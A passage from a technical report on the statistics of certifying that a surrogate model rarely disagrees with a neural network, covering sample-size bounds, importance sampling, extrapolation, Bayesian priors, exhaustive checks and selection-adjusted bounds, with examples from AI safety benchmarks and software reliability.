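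Stopping early doesn't save tests on average either. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study evaluations that check whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, where a "clean sheet" is a record with no successes. Their lower bound covers testers who decide as they go when to stop. In its simplest case, with only one kind of trial, a tester must collect on average at least

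ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

clean results before certifying an agent that never succeeds. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.05 this is 298.1, and the ordinary fixed test needs 299 because the number must be whole.

The proof resembles the one above. Suppose a tester who has seen only clean results stops after N of them, where N may depend on private random choices. An agent with a success rate just above ε produces no successes in N trials with probability about (1 − ε)^N, and this probability, averaged over N, must be at most δ. Because (1 − ε)^N flattens as N grows, stopping early raises the average more than running the same number of extra tests lowers it. A tester who sometimes stops early must therefore run more extra tests at other times than the early stops saved.

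All these arguments start from a perfect surrogate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) extends the idea to systems with a background failure rate p₀. Its argument compares two systems with failure rates p₀ and p, matching their random outcomes so that the results differ on each test with probability only p − p₀. By the union bound, the chance of any difference over n tests is at most n(p − p₀). If a tester using 10,000 inputs has a 95% chance of certifying a surrogate with a 0.1% disagreement rate, it must have at least a 50% chance of certifying one with a 0.1045% rate.

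Small differences in disagreement rate take many more tests to detect when the surrogate already disagrees on some inputs. The same paper shows that the number of tests needed to separate p₀ from p₀ + d, for small d, grows in proportion to p₀(1 − p₀)/d². Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 1.1% takes more than 50,000 tests on average if each kind of error may happen 5% of the time, while excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 when the surrogate never disagrees. Showing a slight improvement in a surrogate that disagrees regularly, such as the 4-bit copies that Bazinet and colleagues tested, therefore takes much more data than the rule of three would suggest.

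### Required sample sizes

Solving (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ for n gives the smallest clean test that certifies a tolerance ε:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Tolerance ε | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one input per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3.5 days |
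| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Running tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation, so the number of tests in the last row is still impractical for most pairs of models. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure of 3 billion runs for certifying a program's failure rate at one in a billion by sampling alone.

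These test sizes are sufficient only if the test finds no disagreements. A surrogate whose true rate is a third of the tolerance passes the 95% test only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate must be about one twenty-eighth of the tolerance. For that chance of certifying one in a million, an engineer needs a surrogate that disagrees about once in 28 million inputs, or a larger test that allows a few disagreements.

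The same limit applies when interpretability researchers certify other claims by sampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) identifies which parts of an image classifier belong to a circuit, a small set of components responsible for some behaviour. It repeats the search under random deletions and counts how often each component appears. With 1,000 repetitions, a component that appears every time can be certified only for an inclusion probability of up to 0.985. The method allows a total error of 0.1% across 3,840 components, which makes the numerator about 15 instead of 3, and 15/1,000 is 1.5%. The paper's usual thresholds, between 0.7 and 0.9, are well below this limit and take only 53 to 154 repetitions to certify, so 1,000 is more than enough for them.

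### Tests against volume of use

A low bound can still allow many disagreements once the surrogate is in heavy use. After 10,000 tests without a disagreement, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 0.03%, which allows about 30,000 disagreements in 100 million calls. In general, n such tests allow about 3M/n expected disagreements in M calls, so lowering that number to one takes about three times as many tests as calls.

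A counting argument leads to the same conclusion without needing a confidence level. Suppose that exactly one of the 100,010,000 inputs in testing and use combined produces a disagreement. If all the inputs are independent draws from D, the disagreement is equally likely to occur on any of them, so it has about a 0.01% chance of occurring in the 10,000 tests and will almost certainly occur in use instead.

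A still stricter requirement is that the surrogate probably never disagree with the network during use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider the risk that an agent succeeds at least once in a campaign of B attempts. For a task with a single step, certifying at 95% confidence that this risk is at most 1% takes about 298 tests per attempt, all without a success. For a surrogate called 100 million times, the same calculation gives roughly 30 billion tests, all without a disagreement.

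Such figures are much less alarming for a surrogate that is rarely used. If an auditor uses a decision tree to review 200 loan decisions a year, 10,000 tests without a disagreement limit the expected number of disagreements to 0.06 a year, provided that the test inputs resemble the decisions under review. Whether a test is large enough depends on how the surrogate will be used and how serious a disagreement would be.

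### The same calculation for safety benchmarks

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to sets of prompts that developers use to check whether a language model gives harmful answers. The event counted is a harmful output instead of a disagreement, but the probability of a clean result is still (1 − p)^n. Kaur looked at eight sets of between 250 and 2,100 prompts. For a model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts, the chances of a clean result are:

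| Prompt set | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 12.2% |

Even the largest set of prompts is too small to rule out a disagreement rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, which takes 2,995 prompts with no disagreements. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a set of 10,000 prompts would contain no disagreements 90.5% of the time.

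Kaur views the benchmarks more favourably as tests for more common harms. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. A clean result on AdvBench would give a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and recommends that developers publish the bound. Testing a surrogate on a few hundred inputs is similarly useful for checking whether it disagrees with the network on 1% or more of inputs.

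The calculation uses assumed harm rates because few developers publish measured ones. It also treats the prompts as independent. As Kaur notes, the prompts in many benchmarks come from a few templates, so clean results are somewhat more likely than the percentages suggest.

Kaur also compares how strongly a clean result and a single observed failure favour one of two hypotheses, that the harm rate is some value p or that it is half of p. The evidence is measured in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and p = 0.001%, a clean result carries 0.004 bits and a single harmful output carries almost one, about 266 times as much. At p = 1%, the clean result carries more, 3.8 bits against 2.8, but both results favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would have produced about five harmful outputs. At very low rates, a single disagreement found in a modest test is much stronger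 evidence about the surrogate than a clean record would have been.

### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants reached these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. This was reasonable, since it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft suffers at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that such requirements prompted their 1993 paper, which asked whether anyone could show that a program meets them.

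Their analysis assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer starts with no useful knowledge of that rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half. Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours would require a failure-free test of 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. A different form of prior ignorance changes the details but cannot close a gap of that size, and Littlewood and Strigini report that the classical approach gives results within about a factor of ten of these. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it before the test.

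They also considered the developer's record. If a method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one is acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of being unacceptable. Similarly, if a method for building surrogates has produced a short run of faithful ones, that is only weak evidence that the next surrogate will be faithful.

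Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give the test record of a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. An engineer who corrects a surrogate after each disagreement should expect further testing to become less useful in a similar way.

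Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. To meet that target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs per second would need a failure rate below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

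How much a system is used affects this result in the same way as for surrogates. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, and the system receives only one input a month in service, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems fit this case, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. But a surrogate that people consult occasionally, and that a computer can run in milliseconds, comes much closer to it.

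Butler and Finelli were most concerned about extrapolation from feasible tests. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If their failures are independent, each pair will fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test will still show no joint failures about 92% of the time, and engineers who took that as proof of independence would believe the system more than 300 times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicted. The experiment could detect the dependence only because the programs failed often enough to observe.

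IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, only partly reflects this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one section of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while another accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

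## Ways to claim rates below 1/n, and the assumption each one adds

A tester who knows only a surrogate's results on n test inputs cannot certify a disagreement rate far below 1/n. Testers often have other information that can justify a lower rate, such as which inputs the surrogate handles badly, how narrowly it agrees with the network on the others, how similar surrogates have performed, or that there are few enough possible inputs to check them all. If that information is wrong, the lower rate may be wrong too.

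### Sampling where disagreements are likely

Suppose a tester divides the possible inputs into regions, knows the probability w_h that an input from D falls in region h, and tests each region separately. The disagreement rate is then a weighted sum of the rates p_h inside the regions:

p = Σ w_h p_h.

In stratified sampling, a rare region has a small weight, so even a modest number of tests inside it gives a very low upper bound on its contribution to p.

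In an invented example, an engineer expects a surrogate to fail only on legal citations, which make up 1 in 10,000 inputs. The engineer tests 3,000 legal citations and finds no disagreement. The rule of three bounds the disagreement rate on legal citations at 0.1%, so they contribute at most 0.1% of 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to p. Ordinary sampling would need about 30 million tests with no disagreement to reach the same bound.

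One in ten million is a bound on p only if the models never disagree outside the region. If the tester also draws 10,000 inputs from outside it and finds no disagreement, the ordinary bound there is 0.03%, which is 3,000 times the region's contribution. Either part's bound could be wrong, so the tester can compute each at 97.5% confidence, and by the union bound their total, 0.037%, holds with 95% confidence. Drawing all 13,000 inputs from D and finding no disagreement would have given a bound of 0.023%.

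The claim that no disagreements lie outside the region therefore needs support other than the tests. An engineer's hunch about legal citations does not guarantee it, but the construction of the surrogate sometimes does. For example, if g is a copy of f with one component replaced, and both the old and the new component output exactly zero outside the region, f and g must agree there.

Importance sampling extends the same idea to any distribution q that favours likely disagreements. The tester draws inputs from q and corrects for the choice by weighting each one:

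p̂ = (1/n) Σ [D(x_i)/q(x_i)] · 1[f(x_i) ≠ g(x_i)], summed over i = 1, …, n.

The last factor is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. If q is 1,000 times as likely as D to produce some input, a disagreement on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a disagreement. The average of p̂ over repeated tests equals p, provided that q can produce every input from D on which the models disagree.

When the test finds no disagreements, p̂ is zero and the tester needs an upper bound on p. If every disagreement lies where the weight D/q is at most W, inputs drawn from q produce disagreements at a rate of at least p/W, so n clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 3W/n on p. This is below 3/n only if W is below 1. The weights average 1 over draws from q, so they cannot all be below 1. The tester must assume that disagreements occur only on inputs that are more likely under q than under D.

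An estimate can also be correct on average and still too low almost every time. For example, one group of disagreeing inputs might have probability 1 in 100,000 under D but only 1 in 100 million under q. A test of 10,000 draws from q misses the group 99.99% of the time, and the estimate is then too low by 1 in 100,000. In the remaining 0.01% of tests, a single draw with weight 1,000 adds 0.1 to the estimate, which brings the average up to the correct value.

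### Importance sampling on language models

Rare outputs of a language model are hard to estimate for the same reason as rare disagreements. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimators of the probability that a random input makes a model rank a particular token first. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Each token in an input is drawn independently, so the probability of the whole input, D(x), is easy to compute. Nobody knows D(x) for web text, so a tester could not calculate the weights.

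To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimator only 65,536 runs of the model. Two of the estimators use importance sampling. One samples input tokens independently, but more often picks those expected to raise the target token's score, based on the model's gradients. The other changes an input one token at a time and more often samples inputs on which the target scores highly. Both beat ordinary sampling and the extrapolation methods in the same study. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models.

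Many of the raw estimates were zero, however, and the scoring rule cannot handle zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate through a formula with three adjustable constants, which they fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester would not have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same estimators on the same benchmark without that step. They found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, meaning that the search found no input that triggers the token. In a test of a surrogate, the same failure would look like perfect agreement.

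In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, applying importance sampling to the model's random answers instead of its inputs. They drew answers from a copy of the model, steered towards harmful behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They mixed the original model's probabilities into the copy's so that the copy could produce every answer the original could.

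The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 direct samples per prompt and left out the prompts for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The check therefore covers probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but some of the reported estimates are far lower. For example, the model Phi-4 has an estimate of 5 in a trillion for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another language model reworded that question 25 times, the highest estimate for a new version was 0.15%, about 300 million times larger. An extremely low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts.

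A tester with a good way of searching for disagreements can also treat a failed search as evidence, without any weights. Kaur describes such a search by two numbers, the chance that it finds a harmful output in an unsafe model and the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed search gives 3.17 bits of evidence for the acceptable model. Getting the same amount of evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% takes about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful outputs. If the search succeeds 90% of the time against both models, a failed search is not evidence for either.

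Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and the real ones are hard to estimate. For a surrogate, a tester could plant disagreements in copies of the network and count how often the search finds them. That rate would apply to the real surrogate only if its own disagreements are as easy to find as the planted ones.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of disagreements ignores how close each agreement was. The margin on an input measures this. It is the surrogate's score for the source network's top token minus its highest score for any other token, so a negative margin is a disagreement. If a test on n inputs finds no disagreements, a tester can fit a distribution to the n positive margins and estimate how much of it lies below zero.

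Suppose 1,000 margins average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the disagreement rate is about 1 in 3.5 million, far below the rule-of-three bound of 0.3%. But suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a different group, such as text in a language missing from the surrogate's training data, and the models always disagree on this group. The true rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, about 350 times the estimate. About 90% of samples of 1,000 would contain no input from this group, and in those samples the normal curve would fit just as well.

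Wu and Hilton tried this approach as a baseline, fitting a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

Their more elaborate method starts from the vector that the model computes just before its output scores. It splits each input's vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. From n inputs this gives n² artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the target token rank first. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens. Overestimating is the safer error for an upper bound, but the method isn't guaranteed to always overestimate.

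Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results, because it can work when a search cannot. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given output. Importance sampling would not find such an input, but treating the output as random immediately gives the right probability.

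Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. The probability of reaching a high score is the probability of reaching a first threshold, times the probability of reaching a second threshold after passing the first, and so on. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a total probability of one in a million, and each step can be estimated from a few hundred samples. At every threshold, the method discards the internal vectors that fall short, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random within a distribution fitted to the model's typical vectors.

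The fitted distribution is the added assumption. Parulekar and Liu chose one with heavier tails than the normal, after normal versions did about five times worse in tuning. Their estimates were less biased than those of the vector-splitting method but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. They traced the low estimates, which were most visible on hexadecimal strings, to tails that the fitted distribution described badly. Which method scored better depended on whether the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The benchmark is uncertain at the bottom of its range, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

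Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a test set to the riskiest prompts in a much larger one. For each prompt, they computed the probability P that the model gives a particular harmful answer, which is usually above zero even if the model has never given that answer. They converted P to a score ψ = −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts under fairly general conditions that

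ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. The method assumes that the ten prompts already lie on the straight part of the line, and that later prompts come from the same distribution.

They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest P among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, fitting a curve to all the prompts instead of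 the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts are useful estimates but not bounds. For a surrogate, P would be the probability that g chooses a token other than the network's first choice. The same extrapolation could then help a tester decide whether a larger test is worth running.

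### Prior beliefs about the rate

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for p, which describes what the tester believes before the test, and uses the test results to update it to a posterior distribution. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, gives almost the same answer as the exact binomial bound. After n clean tests, p is below about 3/(n + 1) with 95% posterior probability. The next input produces a disagreement with probability 1/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's record of successful products.

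A uniform prior therefore doesn't justify a rate far below 1/n, but other priors do. Winkler and colleagues examined several that statisticians call noninformative because they are meant to add no information to the data. For the contrast agent with no reactions in 167 patients, the 95% bound ranged from 1.8% down to almost zero depending on the prior, so these priors aren't neutral. They also give half their weight to rates above 50%, which no doctor would expect of a contrast agent.

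Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects existing knowledge instead of one that is cautious by habit. They set the prior mean for the new agent to the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% bound falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. An engineer who has measured the disagreement rates of many surrogates built by the same method could set a prior in the same way, assuming that the new surrogate resembles the old ones.

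Fitting a curve to two judgments can add beliefs that nobody stated. The prior for the contrast agent gives about a two-thirds chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million. That probability comes only from the shape of the fitted curve. The data from the 167 patients could hardly test it, yet much of the low bound depends on it.

The extreme case is a prior that gives some weight π to exact equivalence, p = 0, and spreads the rest evenly over the other rates. With π = 50%, just 18 clean tests raise the probability of exact equivalence to 95%, and the 95% upper bound on p becomes zero. A larger π makes the figure for the next input as small as the tester likes, from the same 10,000 clean tests:

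| Prior weight on p = 0 | Chance that the next input disagrees, other weight spread evenly | Same chance, other weight placed as badly as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 36,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.7 million |

The figures in the middle column are so low because, for surrogates that are not exactly equivalent, the prior spreads its weight evenly over all disagreement rates. Most of that weight falls on high rates, which a clean test easily rules out. A surrogate that disagrees on 1 in 100,000 inputs would usually pass the test, but the prior gives almost no weight to rates that low.

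Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a more cautious approach, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance that two programs are identical. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that gives the worst result after the tests. Here the worst prior places all the remaining weight on a single rate z, and the chance that the next input disagrees is the largest value, over all z, of

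(1 − π) z (1 − z)^n / [π + (1 − π)(1 − z)^n].

With π = 50% and 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case z is about 1 in 7,800. A surrogate with that disagreement rate would pass all 10,000 tests 28% of the time, so there is still a real chance that the surrogate under test has that rate.

As the right-hand column of the table shows, the worst-case figure for a given prior weight falls in proportion to 1/n, so a figure far below 1/n has to come from the prior. To claim a rate of one in a billion after 10,000 tests without a disagreement, an assessor must have been about 99.997% sure before testing that the two models are identical.

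Putting some prior weight on exact equivalence (p = 0) is reasonable for a surrogate produced by a conversion meant to preserve every output, but hard to defend for a transcoder trained to approximate a network. Without that weight, the worst prior gives no useful limit, because someone who is certain of a high disagreement rate stays certain after any number of clean tests.

### Checking every input

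If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the tester can run f and g on all of them. Interpretability researchers often study small networks that add two whole numbers modulo 113. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. If the models disagree on k of them, the disagreement rate for uniformly random inputs is exactly k/12,769, with no confidence parameter. For any other distribution over the same inputs, the rate is the total probability of the k disagreeing inputs.

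This assumes that the list of inputs is complete and that both models give the same outputs in use as they gave in the check. The second assumption can fail on parallel hardware, where the order of additions can vary between runs, which can change the rounding and reverse a near-tie between two outputs.

A partial check also gives a better bound than the rule of three when it covers a large share of the inputs. If the models disagree on M of N inputs, a random sample of n different inputs misses all M with probability

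C(N − M, n)/C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^M.

The bound on M is the largest value for which this probability is at least δ. Survey statisticians call this kind of adjustment a finite-population correction. For the 12,769 inputs of modular addition:

| Different inputs checked, all agreeing | Most disagreements possible at 95% confidence | Bound on the rate | Ordinary 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 0.28% | 0.30% |
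| 3,000 | 11 | 0.086% | 0.10% |
| 6,385 | 4 | 0.031% | 0.047% |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.025% |
| 12,769 | 0 | 0 | 0.023% |

The correction is small until the sample covers much of the domain. The bound doesn't fall below 1/n until the tester has checked 9,914 inputs, about 78% of the total.

Checking every input quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. The models that Wu and Hilton tested have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which makes about 2.3 billion two-token inputs, fewer than the 4.3 billion runs they made for each distribution. At a million runs per second, checking every three-token input would take 3.6 years, and every four-token input about 170,000 years. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network over a whole set of inputs without running each one, can sometimes cover larger domains.

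When the domain is too large to check completely, checking every common input can still help. Suppose a company's records show that 100,000 distinct queries account for 99% of the requests to a network. The tester checks all of them, then draws 10,000 inputs at random from the remaining 1% of requests, and finds no disagreements. The 95% upper bound on p is 1% of 0.03%, or three in a million. With 110,000 ordinary draws from D, the bound would be nine times higher. The limit on what n tests can certify doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that D covers so many inputs that repeats are rare, and most of these requests are repeats. This bound depends on the 99% share being accurate, but requires no assumption about where the disagreements are. If the common queries made up only 90% of requests, the bound would be 0.003%, slightly worse than the one from ordinary sampling.

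## Surrogates fitted, chosen or revised with the test inputs

The bound of about 3/n for a clean test assumes that the engineer settled on g before drawing the test inputs. Engineers often break this condition, because the inputs where a surrogate errs are also the most useful for improving it.

In an extreme, invented case, the surrogate is a lookup table that holds the network's answers to 10,000 test inputs and returns "reject" for every other input. It never disagrees with the network on those 10,000 inputs, so the formula gives a 95% bound of 0.03%. If the network accepts half of all inputs, the true disagreement rate is close to 50%. The binomial bound assumes that each test input produces a disagreement with probability p, but the engineer built the table from the test inputs, so the probability of disagreement on them is zero.

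Choosing between surrogates by their test results causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose an engineer trains 100 surrogates with different settings, none of them on the test inputs, runs them all on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one that never disagreed with the network. If all 100 have a true disagreement rate of 0.05%, each has a 0.67% chance of showing no disagreements. If their results are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one shows none, and the engineer then reports a 95% upper bound of 0.03% for a surrogate whose true rate is 0.05%.

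### The PAC bound for a choice among M surrogates

Learning theorists repair the bound with a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement rate is at most ε. For a single surrogate fixed before the draw, this is the clean-test bound again: a surrogate with p above ε passes n tests with probability at most e^(−εn), which is at most δ when

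n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

Now suppose that the engineer has M surrogates, all fixed before the draw, and may pick any of them that passes a clean test. The choice can go wrong only if at least one surrogate with a rate above ε passes. Each such surrogate passes with probability at most e^(−εn), and there are at most M of them, so by the union bound the chance that any of them passes is at most M e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

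n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The engineer may choose among the clean surrogates by any method, such as taking the smallest or the easiest to read, because the guarantee holds for all of them at once.

| Surrogates compared, M | 95% bound after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030% | 2,996 |
| 10 | 0.053% | 5,299 |
| 100 | 0.076% | 7,601 |
| 1,000 | 0.099% | 9,904 |
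| 1 million | 0.168% | 16,812 |

Choosing among M = 100 surrogates raises the bound from 0.030% to 0.076%, and each further tenfold increase in M adds 0.023 percentage points. M must include every surrogate the engineer ran on the test inputs, even those that did badly and are left out of the report.

If the best of the M surrogates disagrees with the network on some test inputs, the engineer computes the exact binomial bound with δ/M in place of δ. With two disagreements in 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.12% for a surrogate chosen from 100, compared with 0.063% for one tested alone.

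The union bound doesn't need the candidates' results to be independent. It is nearly exact when they are, and loose when the candidates resemble each other. With 100 identical copies, choosing among them changes nothing, and the correct bound is still 0.030%. If an engineer produces the candidates by slightly varying one training setting, the union bound's correction for choosing among them is probably larger than necessary.

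Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, use a union bound in a privacy audit. They test whether an attacker can tell, from a series of released models, that a planted record was in the training data. The attack compares a score with a threshold, and its error rates give a lower bound on how much the models leak. The best threshold is unknown beforehand, so they calibrate a grid of thresholds on separate runs, compute Clopper-Pearson intervals at each one and report the strongest result under the union bound. An engineer choosing the depth of a decision-tree surrogate could likewise compute an interval for the disagreement rate at each depth and apply a union bound across the depths.

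### Surrogates fitted to the test inputs

When a program fits the surrogate to the test inputs, the candidates include every surrogate that the program could have produced. If there are infinitely many, ln M is infinite, but the engineer can still get a bound by dividing δ unequally among them. If candidate g receives δ_g and the shares sum to at most δ, the union bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate with a clean test has a disagreement rate of at most ln(1/δ_g)/n.

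A common way to set the shares is by length of description. The engineer chooses a code that writes each possible surrogate as a string of bits, in which no surrogate's string is the beginning of another's. A result known as Kraft's inequality then says that the sum of 2^(−b) over all surrogates, where b is the number of bits, is at most 1. A surrogate of b bits can therefore receive the share δ/2^b, and its bound after a clean test is

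p ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The engineer must choose the code before seeing the test inputs, because a code designed afterwards could give the selected surrogate a very short description.

A decision tree with 15 questions and 16 leaves can be described in 257 bits. Each question takes 14 bits to pick one of 64 input features and one of 256 thresholds, each leaf takes one bit for accept or reject, and the shape of the tree takes 31 bits. If the tree agrees with the network on all 10,000 inputs that the engineer used to fit it, the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate is 1.8%. Only 0.03 percentage points of that come from ln(1/δ), and the rest comes from the length of the description.

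The formula needs too many test inputs to be useful for large surrogates. A transcoder with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to store uncompressed, so certifying a disagreement rate of at most 1% would require about 1.1 billion test inputs with no disagreements.

Holding out fresh data usually gives a much better bound. If the engineer fits the tree to 8,000 of the 10,000 inputs and finds no disagreement on the other 2,000, the bound is 0.15%, a twelfth of the 1.8% obtained from the tree's description and all 10,000 inputs. A held-out set of 166 inputs without a disagreement would be enough to match that 1.8%. The surrogate's size doesn't affect the held-out bound, because the engineer fixed the surrogate before looking at the held-out inputs.

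The comparison is closer when the engineer only chooses among 100 finished surrogates. Using 5,000 inputs to choose a surrogate and the other 5,000 to test it gives a bound of 0.06% if the test finds no disagreements, compared with 0.076% from the union bound on all 10,000. Holding out inputs gives a tighter bound whenever the final test uses more than about 39% of the inputs. With the union bound, every input can inform the choice, which helps when the candidates differ only slightly.

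### Testing again after a failure

Held-out inputs are no longer a fresh test once they have been used to revise the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with its network on 10 of 10,000 held-out inputs, and an engineer adds those ten inputs to the surrogate as exceptions. A second run on the same 10,000 inputs finds no disagreements, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But the exceptions cover only ten inputs that may never come up again, so the true rate is still about 0.1%.

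Drawing new inputs for each attempt avoids this mistake, but repeating the test until the surrogate passes is still a mistake. An engineer who draws fresh sets of 299 inputs until one has no disagreements has, as before, a 64% chance of passing a surrogate with a 1% disagreement rate within 20 tries, and is certain to pass it eventually. Waiting for 299 agreements in a row, restarting the count after each disagreement, has the same flaw. At a 1% disagreement rate, such a run arrives after about 1,900 inputs on average.

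The failed attempts contain the missing evidence. If the first clean set comes on the 14th try, the 13 failed sets will typically contain about 41 disagreements. Pooling all 4,186 inputs gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.3% on the disagreement rate, which is above the true rate of 1%.

Pooling works only if the engineer tested the same surrogate throughout. If the engineer revises it after each failure, the earlier results apply only to earlier versions, but the union bound still applies over attempts. An engineer who plans at most 20 attempts can give each a twentieth of δ, and a tolerance of 1% then takes 600 clean inputs per attempt instead of 299. The chance of certifying any bad surrogate in the series is at most 5%, however the engineer uses the failures to revise the next version. This holds because the engineer draws each set of inputs after finishing the version it tests.

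### Angluin's sampled check

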